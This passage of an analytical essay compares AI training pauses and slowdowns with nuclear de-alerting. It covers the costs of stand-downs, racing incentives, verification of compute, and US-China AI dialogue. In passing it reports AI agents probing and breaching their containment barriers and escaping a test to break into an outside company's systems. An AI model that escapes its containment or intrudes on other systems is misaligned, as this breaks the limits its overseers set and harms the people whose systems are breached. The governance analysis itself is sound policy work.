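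A promise to stop at a known danger point would be another way to act before an incident. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. The American bomber stand-down of 1991 shows that a government can act without waiting for an accident, though it came at a moment of unusual political opportunity.

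### Whether practice makes the next halt quicker

Those who think stand-downs are workable can reply that a company learns by doing them, even if the early ones come too late. A shorter halt costs less, and people will then accept one on weaker evidence. It is worth stopping if

*chance that the warning is real × harm avoided > days stopped × cost per day*

Suppose the harm avoided equals the cost of stopping for 100 days. A 14-day halt then makes sense only if the chance that the warning is real is above 14%, but a two-day halt makes sense if it is above 2%. A company that could stop and restart within two days might therefore act on a suspicion, before an incident.

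OpenAI's record gives this some support. After July it needed at least four weeks to get its largest training run going. In September it stopped a wider range of work and restarted within 11 days, partly because it had already built much of the monitoring and isolation. But the September breach was also much smaller, so practice explains only some of the difference.

Stopping went less well than restarting. The September run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, roughly five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. A drill would expose this sort of fault. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before restarting.

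More alarms may also make people quicker to dismiss them. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes approved flawed training environments because they thought the automatic warnings were false alarms.

The AI commentator Zvi welcomed OpenAI's willingness to pause and wrote that it was "not mere cheap talk" if the company kept its word. But he doubted that OpenAI could meet the challenges ahead while it treated them as a practical engineering problem. The September halt illustrates his worry, because OpenAI repaired the barriers around its models and restarted without first finding a way to stop the models testing those barriers. The agent had caused the incident through behaviour that its training already penalised.

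Practice at returning missiles to alert is dangerous, as Bailey and Barish warned, but practice at restarting AI models makes the next halt easier to accept for a company that stops alone.

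## Whether rival states and companies could slow down together

If two AI rivals pause together, each has to worry that the other will restart first. Defenders of nuclear alert raise the same objection to de-alerting, because a country that returned its missiles to alert first could strike before the other had finished. A shared AI slowdown would be easier to maintain if a head start mattered less in AI than with missiles, and if each side could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

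### What a 60-day head start is worth

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, according to a summary by Fudan University. Suppose two countries stop training at the same level, and one secretly restarts 60 days before the agreed date. If its progress continues at that rate,

*advantage = 2^(days early ÷ doubling time) = 2^(60 ÷ 120) ≈ 1.4*

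If both countries had stopped with models that could complete 10-hour tasks, the cheater would have a model that could complete 14-hour tasks by the time the honest country restarted. After that, both would improve at the same rate, and the cheater would stay 60 days ahead. If inspectors caught the restart after ten days and the honest country resumed at once, the cheater's model could complete tasks only about 6% longer.

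A 40% advantage is worth having, but the honest country's models and nuclear deterrent would still work. A few hours' head start with missiles might be enough to destroy the other country's silos, and the victim could not catch up afterwards. A government that suspected its rival of restarting AI training could usually take a week or two to find out. The main exception would be an ability that appears suddenly, such as breaking into well-protected networks, where a 60-day lead might matter a great deal.

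### When a small lead could grow

This calculation assumes steady progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If better models also do research faster, a 60-day lead is worth more the later it comes.

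*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two countries, measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0, and getting from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. By Gan's equations, the first two months cover about 3% of the scale and the last two about 40%. A country 60 days behind would hardly notice the gap at first, but it would be only at about 0.6 when its rival reached 1.

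Some people expect the winner of such a race to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the payoffs as someone with this view would see them. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Racing is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*, and holding back is worth 3*p*. Racing is better whatever *p* is, so a country would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. There is more hope for restraint in the re-alerting game, where each country prefers to stay off alert if it is confident that the other will.

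Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores are wrong because racing makes people more likely to lose control of AI, and a rival that expects to be dominated may go to war to prevent it. They also doubt that winning would bring domination. If these dangers reduce the score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, racing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*, and holding back is better once *p* is above 0.8. That requires a lot of trust. Inspections could help build it, whereas under the original scores they would help only if they led to a penalty or a quick response.

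The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects the premise that recursive self-improvement in software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, the steady calculation is the better guide.

### How long a joint pause could last

In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, because both countries keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats in the third year can move much faster than one that cheats in the first. A country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later.

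The leader needs closer monitoring to deter cheating when it has less time to respond. Gan assumes that each country will pay no more for this monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In the main example, the cost exceeds that gain once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

| Assumption | How long both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matching safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
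| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would not start |

These figures are illustrative. The 12-month figure is a judgement Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the costs and benefits to each country are also assumptions. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the best case in the table.

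The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. A missile with its warhead in storage takes about as long to restore in the fifth year as in the first, unless crews have practised. If an AI pause did not limit chip production, each side could restart faster with every month that passed, so a long pause would probably need to limit new chips as well.

### What an inspector could see

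A slowdown in releases is the easiest kind to check, because a company can hardly sell a new model without customers noticing, but it also restrains companies the least. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei's essay, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

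Training is harder to check, but a large run leaves physical traces because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements based on a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Governments would have to verify everything above that threshold by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and controlling exports. The analysis covers only specialised AI chips and sets aside legal and sovereignty objections, which might well stop an agreement before the technical problems did.

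Inspectors might also check the cables that connect the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore suggests that slow connections could leave a data centre able to serve users but unable to train models. Reinforcement learning weakens this safeguard because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks.

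The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". A silo stays in place for decades, while a training run may last a few months and produces a file that someone can copy and carry away.

Better methods can also make up for having fewer chips, so inspectors would need to know what researchers were working on. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to find out, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with the kind of access an employee has. Banks already have government supervisors who work this way. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI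 development* quotes his claim that evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This problem would be worse between two rival governments, which would have far more to hide from each other.

Daily use is the hardest to check. The same model on the same chips might write letters for a hospital in the morning and run experiments to help develop its successor in the afternoon. An inspector who counted the chips and read the electricity meter would see no difference. To learn what the model was doing, the inspector would have to read the requests, which would include medical questions, company secrets and military plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial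 Superintelligence* acknowledges that it is unclear how difficult this monitoring would be. Inspectors who watched every large data centre would still miss models that people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

Submarines, like the daily use of AI, are hard to inspect, but a nuclear agreement can exempt them and focus on silos. An AI agreement that exempted daily use would also let companies use their best existing models for research, and the danger of a growing lead comes from that research.

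### Who wants to slow down, and who refuses

In February 2026, before it called for a slowdown, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to give itself more freedom to continue development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei had given similar reasoning in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, where he said the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead and then spending part of it on safety, perhaps six months out of two years.

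Gan's model gives this some support. If the follower keeps racing, some rules that slow only the leader reduce the leader's risk of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower can catch up when AI is at its most capable. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, the rest would be free to carry on, and perhaps the leader too if its lead was narrow.

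In a June statement quoted by the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. The following month, employees of several AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", because society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

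The signatories did not ask anyone to stop. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reported a consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". OpenAI and Anthropic did each pause some work alone that summer, but only for weeks, which is easier for a company to sustain than a year-long pause.

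Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He wants to slow the rate at which models improve, without halting training, and proposes three steps:

1. Every leading AI company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
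3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

He argues that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" for safety research, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Zvi replies that this objection seems to concern a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

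President Trump refuses to slow AI development because he sees it as a contest that the United States is winning. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit of Pacific-rim leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said America opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also said that it had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

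Beijing suspects that a slowdown is meant to hold China back. Asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes his call for "open and inclusive development". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given Beijing reason for suspicion, because he wanted to keep advanced chips from China while everyone slowed down and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

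A pause that froze the United States and China where they stood would preserve the American lead, which might suit Washington better than Beijing, but Trump seems to think he can extend the lead by carrying on. Beijing has no reason to accept second place permanently, and would probably want access to chips in return for pausing, which is what Amodei most wants to deny it.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

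The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements. Their terms are almost identical, but Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

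Neither announcement settled how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun and the governments were establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as hoping that the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

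Five days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

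War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make their actions more transparent. Arms control, by contrast, would limit what each country may build or do. The September agreement leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like and provides no way to verify or enforce anything.

The nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In October 2016, President Obama used the same system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline did not take any missiles off alert or lengthen the time needed to launch them. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information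 about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a voluntary European agreement.

A working AI channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could persuade it to wait. The warning would have to reach the people watching the networks. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.
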